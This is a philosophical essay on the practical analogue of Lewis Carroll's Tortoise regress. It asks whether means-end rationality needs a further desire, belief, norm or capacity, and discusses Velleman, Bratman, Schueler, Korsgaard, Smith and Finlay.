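Kappes acknowledges that such premises risk leading to Curry's paradox, as Simchen's licence did. One response is to adopt a solution that preserves C. Another is to replace "entail" with a different connection between premises and conclusion, but one of the replacements Kappes considers would not cover modus ponens, the rule at issue.

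The practical counterpart would be a desire, D*, that my thirst, my belief about the machine and D* itself should together move me to insert the coin. No further desire about how these three are to work together seems to be missing. But the advantage that Kappes gains for Achilles does not carry over. Carroll's Tortoise expresses its reluctance as a doubt about whether the conclusion follows, and given C, this is a doubt about something it has already accepted. The practical Tortoise can have D* and not insert her coin without doubting anything. D* then goes unfulfilled, as many desires do.

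Her failure would count against her having D* only if nobody could have such a desire without being moved by it. If this holds for desires in general, it holds for thirst too, and her thirst would already have moved her towards the coin. If it holds only for D*, we need to know why, and the fact that D* mentions itself does not seem to be a reason.

Applying D2 to itself doesn't help either. If D2 were an agent's only end, she would want to take the means to her ends, but her only end would be to take the means to her ends, so no action would count as satisfying it. The sentence "this sentence is true" similarly leaves us with nothing to check. Any guidance D2 gives comes from the agent's other ends.

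### Velleman's desire to act in accordance with reasons

In his 1992 paper "What Happens When Someone Acts?", David Velleman proposed a desire with a special role. He was worried that the person herself seems to play no part in the usual account of action, on which a desire and a belief cause her behaviour. He was not trying to solve the practical version of Carroll's regress. *Agency and Alienation*, an essay that rejects the usual account, quotes his description of the problem as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind".

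We take an agent to consider her motives and side with some of them. Velleman looked for something in the mind that does this, and identified it as a desire to act in accordance with reasons. This desire adds its own force to whichever motives seem to provide the strongest reasons. An agent can stand back from her thirst and ask whether to act on it, but she cannot stand back from this desire in the same way, because it is what drives her to ask such questions.

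This desire therefore has a better claim than D2 to be an exception. Whether it would help the practical Tortoise depends on how it works. If she has to act on it as she acts on other desires, she must believe that inserting the coin would be acting in accordance with reasons, and then be moved to insert it, which is the kind of step she does not make. Perhaps instead the desire works on her directly, so that once she believes she has reason to insert the coin, she is moved to insert it without any thought of satisfying a desire. It then avoids the regress, but does so as a disposition to respond to her beliefs about her reasons.

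Wallace's name for views of this type, meta-internalism, has the same ambiguity. In *Three Conceptions of Rational Agency* (1999), he says meta-internalists postulate higher-order dispositions that are part of being a rational agent and that produce motivation by interacting with the agent's beliefs about her reasons. In his 2001 paper, he says they postulate higher-order desires, such as the desire to do what one ought. The regress threatens these views only if the desires are more than dispositions.

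Wallace also has an objection that applies on either reading. He argues in much of his 2001 paper that people can choose to do things without endorsing them, and he says that many of his points there count equally against meta-internalism. In one of his examples, someone who is due to teach a class goes to the beach instead, without really accepting that the pleasures of the beach are a reason to skip it. Such a person may still plan the trip very well, checking the bus times, packing a towel and thinking of an excuse. Wallace calls this sort of intelligence "cleverness", and it seems to be means-end rationality applied to an end that the agent does not endorse.

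A desire to act in accordance with reasons would, if anything, have kept this man in the classroom. It does not explain why he takes the means to spending the day at the beach. Velleman's defender could say that the man thinks he has a reason to check the bus times, given that he is going. But if a "reason" is just whatever serves an end the agent happens to be pursuing, the desire to act in accordance with reasons is hard to tell apart from D2.

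Wallace's objection is persuasive about means-end rationality, which people display even when they act against their better judgement. It is less damaging to what Velleman wanted to explain, since one might think that a man who sneaks off to the beach is not fully in charge of what he does. Wallace himself thinks that rational agents need a capacity for choice in addition to their beliefs and desires, though he does not argue for this directly in the 2001 paper. Such a capacity would not be another candidate for the desire we are looking for.

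### Bratman's end of governing oneself

Michael Bratman's work on planning suggests a more modest role for a desire. People settle on plans before working out the details. Someone who has decided to spend the summer in Rome still has to decide how to get there, and her plan is of little use if she never does. Planning therefore goes together with norms such as means-end coherence. But a planner may ask why she should conform to such a norm on a particular occasion when little would go wrong if she didn't. Bratman thinks the general usefulness of planning does not fully answer this question (*Rational Planning Agency*, 2017).

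He also answers by appealing to self-governance. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) says that someone governs herself at a given time only if a practical standpoint guides her and is coherent enough to make clear where she stands. When the thirsty person is means-end incoherent about her drink, it is unclear where she stands on having it. If governing herself is one of her ends, that end counts against her incoherence on each occasion, however little is at stake.

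In *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman calls the end of governing oneself over time "rationally self-sustaining", which suggests that an agent who has it is under rational pressure to keep it. Even if the other desires lacked this feature, it does not let the end escape the regress, because an agent can keep an end without taking the means to it. The practical Tortoise could keep the end of governing herself for her whole life, see that she would have to become coherent to achieve it, and do nothing about it.

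Bratman says in a note that his argument is for having a certain end, given that one already has the capacities for planning and for governing oneself over time, and not for acquiring a new basic capacity. So the practical regress is no objection to his view, which doesn't offer a way out of it either.

A partial practical Tortoise, however, may benefit from having this end. The woman with the unfinished tax return might notice that she has spent three weekends cleaning the oven, dislike the thought that she isn't running her own life, and get out the receipts. She might also invite her sister over so that embarrassment will make her do it. Bratman would distinguish these two cases, since he thinks that Ulysses manages himself successfully by having himself tied to the mast, but does not govern himself when the sirens call. In either case, she can act on her concern about herself only because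 she takes the means to some of her ends.

### Broad and narrow senses of "desire"

The most direct reply to the regress is that it relies on too narrow a sense of "desire". Finlay notes that philosophers commonly distinguish a narrow, substantive sense of the word from a broad, formal one. In the narrow sense relevant here, a desire has a content that the agent acts on, as when someone who wants a drink looks for ways to get one. In the broadest sense, any disposition to be moved is a desire.

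An ordinary person's readiness to take means is a desire in this broad sense, because if she has an end and believes something is a means to it, she is disposed to be moved to take that means. We could even say the desire's content is that she take the means to her ends, since that is what it leads her to do. Someone could then claim that the practical Tortoise lacks a desire after all, and that giving it to her would cure her.

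This would be true, but the desire is not D2, even though we can describe both as desires to take the means to one's ends. They differ in what the agent has to believe. D2 gets her to insert the coin only if she believes that doing so would be taking the means to one of her ends. The readiness requires only the belief that inserting the coin will get her a drink. A small child who has never thought about ends and means can have the readiness, and will drag a chair to the cupboard to reach the biscuits, but could not act on D2. The regress starts because the agent has to act on the new desire as a further end. The readiness is not a further end, so it does not start the regress.

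The debate about inference has a parallel. Kappes discusses a regress, set out by Luis Rosa, that begins with the assumption that anyone who draws a conclusion must believe that her premises support it. If that belief is a further premise, she needs another belief about the enlarged set of premises, and so on. One response Rosa lists is to keep the belief but deny that it is a premise. Achilles could similarly say that everyone who reasons by modus ponens believes that modus ponens is valid, as long as he doesn't try to help the Tortoise by adding this belief to the premises.

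The broad sense of desire may still not be a good one. Finlay thinks that there is only one concept of desire and that the broad usage is loose talk. On his view, actively desiring something involves mental activity directed at getting it, and a standing desire is a disposition to engage in this activity. A readiness to take the means to any end is not directed at any one thing in this way. It also plays a different role in choice from most desires. The thirsty person may weigh her desire for a drink against her desire to keep her coin, but she does not also weigh her readiness to take means.

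These are reasons to distinguish the two senses, whichever word we use. The argument still shows that the readiness to take means cannot consist entirely of desires in the narrow sense, because an agent must already be able to act on such desires before they can lead her to do anything other than the very thing desired. If we allow for an agent who fails only with causal means, the ability she needs may be smaller than the full means-end step, but it cannot be another desire in the narrow sense. It may well be a desire in the broad sense, but giving her that desire would mean changing how her ends and beliefs work together, which we could not do by giving her one more thing to want.

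Humeans who hold that nothing moves people to act without a desire can accept this conclusion. They need not treat the readiness as a rival source of motivation, because it leads to action only in someone who has ends. A woman who was ready to take the means to any end but had no ends would stand in front of the vending machine and do nothing, like the practical Tortoise.

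## Why believing the means-end principle does not help either

A belief might help the practical Tortoise even if a further desire does not. She knows which means would serve her ends, but perhaps it has never occurred to her that she ought to take them. Suppose we convince her of the means-end principle. She also thinks she has good reason to have the drink, so she concludes she ought to put her coin in the machine.

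The belief that she ought to insert the coin has an advantage over D2 because it names the action. D2 is general, so the practical Tortoise needs a means-end step to get from it to inserting the coin. She reaches the belief by theoretical reasoning, which she is good at. If she always does what she believes she ought to do, she will now insert the coin, though out of a sense of obligation. Her description doesn't rule this out, because she fails to pass from ends to means, not from "I ought to do this" to doing it.

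Her cure would depend on a readiness to act on beliefs about what she ought to do, which she had before we convinced her of anything. A further belief would not supply this readiness to someone who lacked it. Such a person might believe that she ought to insert the coin but not insert it. If we persuaded her that she ought to do what she believes she ought to do, she could conclude that she ought to insert the coin, but she already believed that. The companion to the practical regress is about this second agent, who needs to be able to act on such beliefs before another one can help.

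### Mrs. Ganderhoot

People like this are easy to imagine, at least on a single occasion. In a 1995 story by the philosopher G. F. Schueler, the narrator is on his way to the library when he meets old Mrs. Ganderhoot, who has been waiting in the rain to cross the road. She lists the facts of her situation, and he accepts them all. When she points out that these facts support the conclusion that he morally ought to help her across, he agrees but steps off the kerb without her.

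She wonders whether someone on the other side needs first aid. Nobody does, so he agrees that morality requires him to help her. She then wonders whether he stands to make a lot of money by crossing alone. He doesn't, and he agrees that he ought to help her, all things considered. By this time she is writing down the points he has conceded on a pad in waterproof ink. He sees a gap in the traffic and runs.

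The narrator wants to get across and is good at spotting gaps, so he is not a practical Tortoise. He suffers from weakness of will, failing to do what he judges he should do. Schueler thinks denying that this can happen would be the practical version of Achilles' belief that logic can force a reader to accept a conclusion. A similar weakness affects belief. A man may see that the evidence against his friend is overwhelming, and see what it implies, but still be unable to accept that conclusion.

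Mrs. Ganderhoot is still on the kerb, but she has achieved something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions refusing to intend what one believes one ought to intend as an apparent form of incoherence, distinct from means-end incoherence. Before the narrator accepted her conclusion, he could be unkind without being incoherent in this way, but now he is both.

Schueler's main conclusion is that telling someone he ought to help does not give him a further reason to help, though it may draw his attention to something he has missed. It reports that the facts already give him a reason. If it did add a reason, a complete list of his reasons would have to include the claim that he ought to help. The longer list would support a new "ought" claim, which would add another reason, and so on. The same regress would arise for the claim that he ought to help all things considered.

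An infinite list of reasons is hard to defend as harmless. If the added reasons carry any weight, the case for helping Mrs. Ganderhoot gets stronger each time somebody notices how strong it is, and nobody weighs reasons like that. If they carry no weight, calling them further reasons has little point.

In the vending machine case, if the thirsty person ought to insert her coin, that is because of what the drink is worth to her and what the coin will do. When she judges that she ought to insert it, she is reporting this. Some philosophers hold that people also have a reason to be coherent as such. Schueler's argument does not rule this out, because on their view the extra reason comes from the incoherence she would avoid, not from her judgement that she ought to act.

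Schueler drew an encouraging conclusion for ethics. Philosophers had long puzzled over how a moral judgement could be true and also guide action, but we make "ought" judgements about beliefs, hopes and fears as well. For example, it may be plainly true that you ought to doubt that your car will make it into town, given the noise the engine is making, and seeing this may get you to doubt that it will. So either the same kind of answer is available in ethics or the difficulty arises for all "ought" judgements. This is a good reason not to treat moral judgements as peculiar, but it doesn't explain how judging that you ought to do or think something gets you to do or think it.

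### Blackburn's extra

Schueler's narrator behaves irrationally, but in "Practical Tortoise Raising", also from 1995, Blackburn argues that there is a gap between judgement and choice even when nobody is weak-willed. His Tortoise needs a "brute extra" in order to choose, and needs it as much for taking means to ends as for acting morally. Blackburn is therefore more radical than Humeans who doubt moral requirements but not instrumental ones.

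The extra does not seem to be a desire, since Blackburn's Tortoise prefers lettuce to souvlaki from the start. If it can have this preference and still not choose, a second preference, for acting on its preferences, would be no more use to it than D2 is to the thirsty person. Perhaps the Tortoise only believes that it prefers lettuce and lacks the desire itself. In that case, the example shows that a belief about one's desires is not a desire, but it does not show that every deliberation needs an extra.

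Blackburn claims that the extra element is not one more thing the Tortoise accepts, and that fact and reason do not control it. The regress supports only the first claim, because a step can exercise a rational capacity without depending on a further belief, as Engel pointed out about drawing conclusions.

### Korsgaard's argument against realism

Korsgaard uses the regress against realism about norms. Realists in this sense hold that there are facts about what we have reason to do, that these facts do not depend on how we decide, and that a rational agent discovers and applies them. Suppose one of these facts is that we ought to be means-end coherent. An agent can ask why she ought to apply it to her actions. The realist can answer that she just ought to, but that is another normative fact, and she can ask why she ought to apply that one too.

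The realist might try to stop the questions by appealing to the agent's ends. *Circularity, Naturalism, and Desire-Based Reasons* (Tanyi 2017) sets out the argument. Everyone, perhaps necessarily, has the end of taking the means to her ends, or of acting well, or of doing what reasons support. Following the means-end principle serves that end, so everyone has a reason to follow it. But this gives her a reason only if she has reason to take the means to that end, which is what the principle was supposed to establish. The argument is therefore circular, and Korsgaard thinks the circularity is no accident, because we use the means-end principle to apply any other principle in practice.

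Korsgaard also compares knowledge to a map, and the ability to act to the ability to use the map. In a passage that *Constructivism and particularism* quotes, she writes that this "ability cannot be given by another map". Adding little flags to mark the good routes wouldn't help, since a traveller who cannot use a map cannot use the flags.

The argument could be about what motivates the agent or about what has authority over her. Korsgaard's *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008, first published in 1997) criticises rationalists for failing to explain how the means-end principle can motivate us. It also argues that empiricists cannot explain how the principle can guide us. Tanyi finds that Korsgaard had set motivation aside by 2009. The question then is why a fact about what an agent ought to do should have any authority over her, even if it happens to motivate her.

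Realists have a good answer to this later version. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts their case, a normative fact is simply one that requires you to act in some way. Someone who grants that she ought to insert the coin, but asks why she should do what she ought to do, has not fully understood what she granted. Derek Parfit similarly holds that, for some principles, the question of why to apply them does not arise. Ralph Wedgwood compares the question to asking "Should I do what I should do?" Korsgaard regards this sort of reply as a refusal to answer.

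Schueler's point helps the realist here. If an "ought" judgement reports that there are reasons to act, someone who asks for a reason to comply with it is asking for something that would not be among those reasons. She may still ask whether the judgement is true, or what the reasons are. The realist must answer those questions, and insisting that some facts are normative does not show that the means-end principle states one of them.

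David Copp replies instead that an endless chain of justifications would do no harm. There may be infinitely many theorems in geometry, but no theorem depends on somebody having proved all the others. Similarly, a principle might be justified by its place in an infinite chain that nobody has worked through. Tanyi objects that the agent asking the question is deciding what to do, so she needs an answer she can grasp. That seems a fair demand on advice, but a principle might be justified even if nobody could give her such an answer.

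None of this helps with the version about motivation. The thirsty person may understand that she is required to insert the coin, and never ask why, but still not do it. A realist can reply that an explanation of why she ought to act is not meant to get her to act. Similarly, modus ponens is still valid even though Carroll's Tortoise isn't moved by it. The regress refutes realism only if normative facts motivate everyone who recognises them, and a realist need not accept that they do.

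Korsgaard's own view, constructivism, treats principles of practical reason as solutions to the problem of having to act, rather than descriptions of independent facts. *Constructivism and particularism* accepts her criticism of realism but argues that a similar difficulty affects her principles. On her view, we apply a principle to every case of a certain sort unless there is good reason not to. The agent must judge in each case whether there is such a reason, and the principle cannot make that judgment for her, even if it comes from her own will.

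The chapter proposes that Achilles needs to see that concluding Z is the thing to do, rather than to know a rule. This brings him closer to the particular case. But seeing that something is the thing to do seems to be one more judgement, much like the last one Mrs. Ganderhoot wrote on her pad.

### Logical expressivism

Some philosophers respond to Carroll with logical expressivism, the view that knowing a rule of inference means having a pro-attitude (a favourable attitude like approval or desire) rather than a belief. On this view, to know modus ponens is to favour drawing conclusions of a certain type from premises of a certain type. Supporters argue that this is the only way out of the regress, because a belief in the rule could only supply one more premise, whereas someone who favours drawing the conclusion is already inclined to draw it.

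Corine Besson argued in 2019 that this argument for expressivism does not work. The failure of D2 is one reason to agree with her. Suppose Carroll's Tortoise comes to favour inferring Q whenever it believes both P and that if P then Q. Like D2, this attitude has a general content that the Tortoise must still act on, so adding it helps no more than adding a premise.

An expressivist can answer that the pro-attitude is simply a disposition to draw such conclusions, like a desire in the broad sense. That would stop the regress, but a defender of belief could likewise say that believing modus ponens to be valid partly consists in being disposed to reason by it. Both beliefs and pro-attitudes can be given the roles that the regress rules out for our knowledge of logic, but neither has to be.

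Expressivists about practical judgements face the same choice. If judging that one ought to take the means to one's ends is favouring taking them, then the thirsty person who accepts the means-end principle has acquired something very like D2.

### Inference without a prior belief

People keep looking for a belief because it seems to explain the difference between reasoning to a conclusion and merely being caused to believe it. In an example from Blake-Turner's *The Hereby-Commit Account of Inference* (2020), Hermione believes that whatever Harry recommends is delicious and that Harry recommends burritos, and she infers that burritos are delicious. Ron has the same two beliefs, but they remind him of a new burrito place, whose advertising then causes him to believe that burritos are delicious. Only Hermione has reasoned to the conclusion, and a common explanation is that she first took her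 premises to support it and drew it for that reason.

If taking the premises to support the conclusion is a further premise, Carroll's regress follows. Blake-Turner argues that problems remain even if it plays some other role. We would still have to explain how someone comes to take the premises this way, and the explanation cannot always be another inference. It is also unclear how adding one more cause could turn a mere causal process into reasoning, since someone might take the premises to support the conclusion and still reach that conclusion by a fluke.

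Blake-Turner therefore keeps the state but denies that it comes before the inference. Hermione's two beliefs cause her to draw the conclusion, and in drawing it she takes them to support it. He compares this to promising. If someone asks whether you promise to deliver a message and you nod, the nod itself commits you, even if you didn't first think "I hereby commit to delivering the message". Likewise, Hermione's inference commits her to the claim that her premises support her conclusion, and we can criticise her if they don't. Since the inference constitutes this commitment, she needs no earlier belief about support, and the regress doesn't start.

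Blake-Turner discusses only inferences from beliefs to beliefs but does not want to exclude inferences that lead directly to action. The account seems to carry over to them quite well. Imagine a second customer whose thirst and belief about the machine make her hand tremble, so that her coin drops into the slot. She didn't put it in for the sake of a drink. The first customer did, and we could say that she treated the coin as a way of getting the drink. She didn't need to think first that she ought to insert it.

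It is harder to say what she commits herself to. The best candidate may be a commitment that depends on the end, to inserting the coin given that she is going to have a drink. Wallace's truant teacher can be committed in this way to checking the bus times to the beach while thinking that he ought to be in the classroom. He doesn't accept that he has any reason to go to the beach, which is why her commitment can't be that she ought to insert the coin. Nor can it be only that the coin will get her a drink, because she already believed that, and so does the practical Tortoise.

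Even so, this account describes what someone does when she makes the means-end step, but doesn't explain what gets her to make it. Blake-Turner says that Hermione's premise-beliefs alone cause her conclusion. In the practical case, the end and the belief about means would likewise have to produce the action by themselves, and in the practical Tortoise they don't. The Tortoise makes no transition and so takes on no commitment, even if she believes everything we tell her about how the commitment arises.

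### An operation and what it leaves unexplained

The two regresses seem to support opposite conclusions. A Humean may respond to the case of Mrs. Ganderhoot by saying that beliefs do not motivate people and that a desire was missing. A rationalist may respond to the failure of D2 by saying that the practical Tortoise has plenty of desires but does not grasp the principle that connects them with means. If the missing element must be either a belief or a desire, each argument rules out the other's answer.

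We can avoid the conflict by treating what is missing as an operation on the states the thirsty person already has, rather than as another belief or desire. She has an end and a belief, and being moved by them to insert the coin is something she does with them or something that happens in her because of them. Adding is likewise an operation on numbers. Writing "add these" underneath two numbers does not add them. The belief that one ought to take the means and the desire to take them each contain a description of the operation, and someone can have either without performing it. *Constructivism and particularism* similarly distinguishes the operation of seeing that modus ponens is valid from that of reasoning with it.

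Kant noticed the general problem long before Carroll. Applying a rule to a case takes judgement. If judgement needed rules of its own, we would need more judgement to apply those, and so on. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but cannot be taught.

The practical Tortoise does lack an ability or disposition, which is a state in the loose sense that it lasts. The claim is only that she does not lack a further content, something to believe or want and then act on.

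This answer leaves open how judgements about what one ought to do can lead to action, as they plainly sometimes do. A woman who has put off her tax return may get out her receipts because her sister convinces her that she ought to. Perhaps acting on that judgement is a separate operation from the means-end step, and the practical Tortoise might be able to perform it. Or perhaps it is the same step, with doing what she ought to do as the end. The regresses are compatible with both accounts, and which one is correct determines whether someone could have one ability without the other.

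The answer also does not distinguish acting for the sake of an end from merely being caused to take the means. As Tanyi explains, Korsgaard worries about someone conditioned always to take the means to her ends. This person would pass any behavioural test, but Korsgaard wants an agent to be moved by her own recognition of the connection between means and end. If this recognition is a prior belief, the regress threatens again. If it is part of the step, as Blake-Turner's account suggests, we need to know what makes a step involve recognition. Blake-Turner leaves open whether we can state the conditions for this without relying on the notion of inference.

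A sceptic can also question the authority of means-end rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that she can agree that it is a capacity and not one of her ends, and still ask why she should exercise it. One answer is that means-end coherence is a standard of proper functioning, like the standards for good eyesight. But someone with poor eyesight is not making a mistake by seeing badly, whereas a person who notices that she is means-end incoherent usually feels some pressure to change her mind.

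## What moves an agent from an end to the means

If the practical Tortoise lacks an ability rather than another belief or desire, we should be able to say what ordinary people have that she doesn't. One answer is that they respond to a norm of reason, and another is that they exercise a capacity to combine their ends and beliefs. The third is that they need only their desires, because wanting something already involves being moved towards whatever one believes would bring it about. The dispute goes back to Nagel's remarks about the vending machine.

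### The coin and the pencil sharpener

Nagel asked how thirst and knowledge of a drinks machine combine to make someone put a coin in the slot. He thought it was not enough to reply that human psychology just works this way, because thirst might also make a man want to put a coin in a pencil sharpener, through an obscure compulsion or malicious conditioning, even though he doesn't expect a drink to come out. We could explain and even predict his behaviour by citing the conditioning, but we would not say that his thirst gave him a reason for it.

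Suppose he also has a standing disposition, or a standing desire, to put coins in pencil sharpeners when he is thirsty. His behaviour still makes no sense as a response to thirst. In a passage Finlay quotes, Nagel infers that similar additions do not make the normal case intelligible either. They only seem to help there because the behaviour made sense without them. Nagel's objection to D2 is that a psychological connection can work reliably and still be the wrong sort, whereas the regress objection is that D2 would do nothing for someone who never takes means.

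The comparison is not quite fair, because the thirsty person believes that her coin will get her a drink and the man at the sharpener has no such belief. That belief may be the only difference that matters. But Finlay also describes a version with no missing belief, in which imaginary beings are moved by their desires to do what they think will defeat their ends. One of them wants a drink, believes that only her coin will get her one, and drops it down a drain. Her desire and belief combine as regularly as ours do, and it seems weak to object only that they combine in an unusual way.

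In 1986 Korsgaard imagined a being whose ends never move it to take the means. The being can reason about causes, and so can work out the means to its ends, but "was not motivated by it" (quoted in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*). Korsgaard thought that Hume could not account for true irrationality of this kind. The being is very like the practical Tortoise. But Korsgaard stipulates that it has ends, and someone who thinks that having an end partly consists in being moved towards the means will not accept that stipulation.

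### Responding to a norm

Rationalists conclude from these cases that a rational agent is moved by seeing that taking the means is appropriate. Piper explains in *Nagel's Internalism* that, on Nagel's view, reasons get their power to motivate from the principle of means-end reasoning, according to which certain ends provide reasons for the actions they require.

Even some philosophers with Humean sympathies accept such a norm. Michael Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, argues for it with the case of a man who wants to buy a Picasso. If he has no desire to buy the painting in front of him because he doesn't know that it is a Picasso, we can trace the fault to his beliefs, as Hume would. But if he knows that it is one and still has no desire to buy it, the fault is neither in his beliefs nor in the way he forms new beliefs from old ones. Smith concludes that we must be criticising him by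 a practical norm, on which someone who wants to do one thing, and believes that he can do it by doing another, ought to want to do the other. The norm needs qualifying, because a person's other desires rule out some means. A man who wants money and believes that he could get it by killing his wife for the insurance is not irrational if he has no desire to kill her.

This shows only that there is a standard, and a thing can meet a standard without recognising it, as a stomach meets the standards of good digestion. The rationalist also claims that recognising the norm moves us, since otherwise our disposition to take appropriate means would be mere luck. But a person might see clearly that she ought to be moved and still be unable to bring it about.

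Piper objects that a reason is abstract, like a proposition, and so cannot cause events at particular times and places. Finlay, though no rationalist, supplies a reply. The cause is the agent's state of accepting the reason, and we can still say that the reason motivates her, because thinking of it leads her to act. The reply also covers cases where the agent has no such reason. Parfit (2001) imagines believing falsely that his hotel is on fire. It may then be rational for him to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to. If he jumps, he is moved by something he takes to be a reason.

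But it matters what sort of state this acceptance is. Nagel wrote of general desires that embody our acceptance of the principles of practical reason, and Piper thinks this concedes far too much to the Humean. A desire that embodied our acceptance of the means-end principle would be very hard to tell apart from D2. If the acceptance is a belief instead, it can't help the practical Tortoise, for the reasons given in the case of the thirsty person who is convinced that she ought to insert her coin.

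Smith makes a point that helps the rationalist. Someone who believes P, and believes that if P then Q, may conclude that Q. The first two beliefs explain the third, but they are not her motives for it, because a motive involves having a goal and she need not have one. Similarly, thirst and a belief about the machine could lead, in accordance with a norm, to a desire to insert the coin, even if no attitude towards the norm is among the motives. Broome describes reasoning in roughly these terms, as following a rule for operating on the contents of one's attitudes. The thirsty person passes from intending to have a drink, and believing that she will have one only if she inserts the coin, to intending to insert it. The rule describes this operation and is not a further attitude of hers.

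Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, gives the requirement wide scope, so someone could comply by giving up the end. Seeing that she must satisfy the requirement is therefore not enough to explain why the thirsty person reaches for her coin instead of deciding to go without. Broome's rule does run from the end to the means, but then the rule explains her action, not the requirement.

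The rationalist could appeal to reasons, which seem to run from end to means, since a reason to have the drink is normally also a reason to do what it takes to get one. But this explains her action only if she thinks she has a reason to have the drink, and people take means to ends they see no reason to pursue. The rationalist also can't assume that the requirement itself supplies a reason. Broome is certain that violating the requirement is irrational, but is agnostic about whether we necessarily have a reason to do what rationality requires. He had earlier written as if we do, and says this was careless.

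### A capacity that an agent exercises

By 2011 Smith had a different account of what connects desire and belief. *Beyond Belief and Desire* (Smith 2011) starts from a principle that Davidson accepted. If someone wants to do one thing more than another, and believes himself free to do either, then he will do the first intentionally if he does either intentionally. John wants to get muscly more than he wants anything else, and he is as certain that exercising will make him muscly as he is of anything. Davidson's principle implies that he will exercise if he does anything intentionally.

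Smith denies that this follows. If John is instrumentally irrational, he will not form a desire to exercise, and without that desire he won't exercise. So a desire for the end, even together with a belief about the means, is not enough to produce a desire for the means. In 1961, Carl Hempel had already included a third element in the explanation of action, which he called the agent's being rational. Smith narrows it to a capacity to be instrumentally rational, and adds that John must use this capacity on the occasion as well as have it. Other rational capacities would not do instead. How John came by his belief about exercise doesn't matter here, since he might have got it from a horoscope and still act on it.

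The argument so far assumes that John could want something more than anything else and yet not be moved at all to do what he thinks would achieve it. Someone who thinks wanting includes being moved will reject the example. But in Smith's second case, John does act. He believes he can get muscly either by exercising a lot, which takes longer, or by exercising less and taking pills. He doesn't care how soon it happens and is equally confident of both methods, and he takes the pills.

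There are two possible explanations. John may be fully instrumentally rational, in which case he was indifferent between the methods, picked one, and would have exercised a lot if there had been no pills. Or he may tend not to form desires for means when the reward is a long way off, in which case he might have done nothing without the pills. On both explanations he has the same end and the same beliefs about how to achieve it, and he does the same thing. They differ in what he would have done without the pills, and Smith attributes this difference to how far John has, and is exercising, the capacity.

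This answers the complaint that explaining action by a capacity is empty, like explaining that opium puts people to sleep by citing its power to do so. From a claim about John's capacity, we can infer how he would behave without the pills. In practice, though, it may be hard to tell whether John has a diminished capacity or would rather have results quickly, which would be a difference in what he wants. Smith rules out the second possibility by stipulation.

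Raz doubts that instrumental reasoning is a separate capacity. One teacher believes that she ought to care how well she teaches, but doesn't. Another cares and believes that good teaching requires detailed comments on essays, but never writes any. Raz thinks that both fall short by the same standards. Smith replies that the instrumental capacity has a distinct function. It combines how much someone wants an end with how confident she is that the means will work, and so produces a desire of appropriate strength for the means. This seems right, and it also explains why a thirsty person tries the drinks machine with the lit display before the one that looks broken, which a rule that merely required her to want the means would not explain.

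The capacity need not add anything to John's desires and beliefs. Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, quotes Smith's view that a desire for the means is "nothing over and above" the desire for the end and the belief about means, when these are suitably related. The usual argument for this view is that a fully rational person who wants to stay healthy and believes that exercise is a means to health must want to exercise. Proponents take the best explanation to be that wanting to exercise consists in having that desire and belief, suitably related. Cox rejects this argument but not the view itself. If the view is true, exercising the capacity means bringing the desire and the belief into the right relation, and no third state results.

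Smith's account also requires less thinking from the agent than the rationalist's does. In his half of *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality* (Smith and Harcourt 2004), he treats instrumental rationality as coherence between a person's desires and her beliefs about means, and denies that it has any special connection with reasoning. A thirsty man who sees a tap and turns it on need not have made anything we would call an inference.

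We could call John's capacity a desire in a broad sense, but it would not be a further end for him to pursue. Smith considers the same question about a related capacity. A shopper who wants one of three identical boxes of cereal can simply pick one, and people tend to take the middle one. We could say that she must have wanted the middle one. But if this desire shows itself only when all her other desires leave a tie, and if being rational includes having some such desire, Smith thinks the disagreement over whether the capacity is a desire is merely verbal.

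### Wanting as already seeking the means

Finlay rejects the assumption, which Nagel and Smith share, that something has to carry motivation from the end to the means. The argument is about what it is to desire something:

1. Desiring an end essentially involves having motivation towards it.
2. Motivation is always towards some kind of activity.
3. The activity cannot just be doing the end, since many ends, such as one's children's being happy, are not things that anyone can do.
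4. So it must be the activity of making the end so.
5. To believe that something is a means to an end is to believe that doing it is at least part of making the end so, or helps to.
6. So to have motivation towards an end is to have motivation towards what one believes to be the means.

According to Finlay, rationalists cannot reject the first premise, because they ask how the motivation in a desire gets from the end to the means. They cannot avoid the fourth premise by treating a parent's desire that her children be happy as a desire to make them happy, because the parent would be just as satisfied if the children made themselves happy. They also cannot object that only the vending machine case involves a belief, since even someone who is moved to swallow has to believe that there is liquid in her mouth.

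The doubtful step is the last one, because, as Finlay himself insists, what a person is motivated to do depends on how she thinks of it. If she is motivated to make it so that she drinks, and believes that inserting the coin would do this, it does not follow that she is motivated to insert the coin. Finlay replies that when she does insert it, she does so as a way of getting a drink, and that it is no mystery how thirst moves her to an action described that way. This explains why her action makes sense, but it leaves open whether she could have wanted to get a drink and still left the coin in her pocket.

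Finlay answers that seeking an end is progressive. Before someone knows how to achieve an end, she can seek it by looking for a means. Once she has found a satisfactory one, she is still seeking the end only if she does something more about it. This has some plausibility. If a man says that he is looking for his keys, sees them on the table, and carries on searching under the sofa, we begin to doubt that he is looking for them. But this gives us a condition for saying that someone is still seeking something. We can still ask why, having found the means, she takes it instead of ceasing to seek the end. Finlay says that desire naturally leads her to take it when no other motive interferes. That sounds right, but a natural tendency is weaker than the necessity in his argument's conclusion.

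Finlay also has to answer a charge of triviality. If desire just is motivation, then saying that someone acted because she wanted to means only that she acted because she was motivated to. He replies with the story of Jason, who desires his brother's wife, Libby. Jason is a decent man and hides this all his life. He never flirts with her or does anything to harm the marriage, and nobody else could ever find out how he feels. So his desire is not motivation to do anything that others could observe.

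Instead, Finlay identifies active desire with mental activity aimed at furthering the end. This activity ranges from deciding to act and working out a plan to barely noticing that some choice would harm one's chances. When Jason is offered a job abroad, he briefly counts being far from Libby against it. He recoils from the thought, but in having it he was already protecting his end. Because such mental activity comes before any visible action, it can be among the action's causes. Learning which desire was at work is also informative, since a woman might feed coins into a machine because she is thirsty or because her purse is too heavy.

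A critic can then ask what motivates the mental activity. Finlay has several answers. One is that an explanation need not cite a cause. Learning that a death was a suicide tells us something about it, though the suicide did not cause the killing. Another is that earlier parts of an episode of desiring cause later ones, as when identifying a means leads someone to intend it. What started the episode is a question for psychology, and whatever started it need not have motivated the person.

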